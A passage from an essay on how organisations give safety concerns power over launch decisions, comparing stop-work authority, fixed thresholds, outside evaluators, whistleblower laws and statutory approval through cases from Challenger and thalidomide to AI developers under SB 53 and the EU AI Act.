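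The Rogers Commission, which investigated for President Reagan, blamed the way NASA made decisions. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objections. The commission recommended creating a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA.

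The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Over several years, engineers and managers at both organisations had examined damaged rings, found reasons to accept the damage and flown again, until they regarded it as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance." The engineers' case was weak by the standards that everyone on the call shared.

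An independent official who heard the objections might have stopped the launch if the commission was right, but might have looked at the same charts and approved it if Vaughan was right. A temperature limit with the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch would have stopped the launch in either case. NASA's later history supports Vaughan. The agency created a safety office, but it still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after managers had come to accept foam strikes during launches and had turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the damage.

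### Five devices compared

Several mechanisms can give a worried person more influence than Boisjoly had. The table compares who can use each one and how easily a company can avoid it.

| Device | Who can invoke it | What it binds | Who can revoke it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority | Any worker | The task in hand, until someone checks it | The company, unless a law requires it | Nobody dares to use it, or nobody sees the danger |
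| Threshold fixed in advance | Whoever runs or reads the test | The launch or training run it names | The company, if the company wrote it | It measures the wrong thing, or managers waive it |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | Whatever the contract or law specifies | The company, if it hires the evaluator | The evaluator sees too little, or wants to be hired again |
| Protected disclosure | A worker whom the law covers | How the employer treats that worker | The legislature | The authorities act too late or have no power to stop the launch |
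| Statutory approval | The regulator | Every company under the law | The legislature | The regulator lacks time, expertise or independence |

At Toyota's car factories, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. A false alarm does little harm, so workers can act on a suspicion. But a right to stop work doesn't help if people explain away the warning signs. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to halt an unsafe job. In April 2010 the crew got abnormal readings from a test of whether the well was sealed, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. Eleven people died in the explosion that evening.

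Outside evaluators are more reliable when the company they judge neither chooses nor pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report results just inside the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants, some of which were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. An AI evaluator who depends on a company for access and future work is closer to the position of the auditors whom factories hired themselves.

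### What whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

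The researcher who found a handful of odd test results might not qualify. The law covers her if her job is testing models, but she does not know whether the danger is substantial. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties would fall outside this section of the law, although California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. A monthly update may also come long after the launch on Monday.

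European rules cover more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a whistleblower later suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it was not retaliation. The directive also protects going public in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law or is likely to, so someone who thinks a legal model is dangerous has much weaker protection.

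Both laws do more to protect people who report problems than to control what companies decide. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) want to protect people who refuse to do the work at all. They argue that a developer should not have to choose between her job and her conscience, and propose binding professional codes like those in medicine. If every developer followed the same code, a company could not easily replace one who refused, which would weaken the replaceability argument. But doctors need a licence that they can lose, and software developers don't, so a code for AI developers would probably have to be backed by law.

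### When approval depends on a worried official

Statutory approval puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law then let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the clock. The agency still had not approved thalidomide in late 1961, when doctors elsewhere linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies around the world.

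Neither Kelsey nor Boisjoly could prove their concerns, hers that thalidomide was dangerous and his that the joints would fail, but only Kelsey had the authority to wait. The rule also depended on her, because a less conscientious official could have let the 60-day review period run out. Congress strengthened the law in 1962 so that a drug needed the agency's positive approval.

A regulator can also leave judgments to the company it regulates. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also have to judge models that few people outside the companies understand. Requiring approval would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, which is the strongest reason to limit it to the most capable systems.

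### Decisions by people with something to lose

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he recalls a discussion of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a "Critical" risk. A senior executive asked whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the two highest risk categories unless it could reduce the risk.

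In this case, unease produced a rule, but the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough and could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Saunders also points out that OpenAI could have fired a group member who disagreed, then used the exit agreements it had until May 2024 to stop that person from telling the public or the government.

He proposes that people without a conflict of interest take part in any decision that risks a disaster. He would not rely only on those with money or power at stake, or even on people who have spent years making the system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about its dangers. He says a company should write down the risks to outsiders as well as the benefits, examine both with equal rigor, and have independent people review the result. He ranks "vibes," a general impression that a system is probably harmless,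 lowest as evidence.

Saunders would also require the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a risky decision, but benefits ten times as large might. The margin allows for errors in the company's estimates. If a company overstated the benefits threefold and understated the harms threefold, a claimed ratio of 10 would really be 10/9, barely above 1, and a claimed ratio of 1.1 would be about 0.12.

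Finally, he wants each racing company to write down the conditions under which it would stop, such as having a large enough lead. A company that stopped could stay in business, selling products and making its existing models more reliable but not more capable.

Under these proposals, an outsider may know too little to judge the evidence. An official who gains nothing from a launch may also be too cautious, because people will blame her for a disaster but not for a delay. She could share the decision with someone who represents the people a delay would harm, provided that person owns no stock in the company either.

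### A test for any company

A reader can test a company by picking one specific worry, such as a few dangerous answers in a model's last test, and asking what would happen to that worry. The last column applies the questions to Challenger.

| Question | What counts as a yes | The night before Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the worry have a route? | The person who noticed the problem can reach someone with the power to stop the launch | Partly: it reached NASA's booster managers, but not the officials with the final say |
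| Is there a deadline? | Someone must answer before the launch, and the launch waits if nobody does | No: the launch would go ahead unless someone stopped it |
| Does the decider have no stake? | The person who decides gains nothing from launching on time | No: Thiokol's managers wanted to keep their customer, and NASA's wanted to fly |
| Is there a recorded answer? | The decider gives written reasons that deal with the worry itself | Partly: Thiokol faxed its reasons for launching, but did not say that its engineers still objected |
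| Does ignoring the worry cost anything? | A decider who skips a step loses money, authority or the right to launch | No: no rule penalised the managers for overruling the engineers |

Employees can answer these questions more easily than outsiders. An outsider can ask how many concerns staff raised through the company's channel in the past year, how many of those concerns led to a delay, and who decided. If the company says nobody raised any, the outsider can then find out whether staff know the channel exists.
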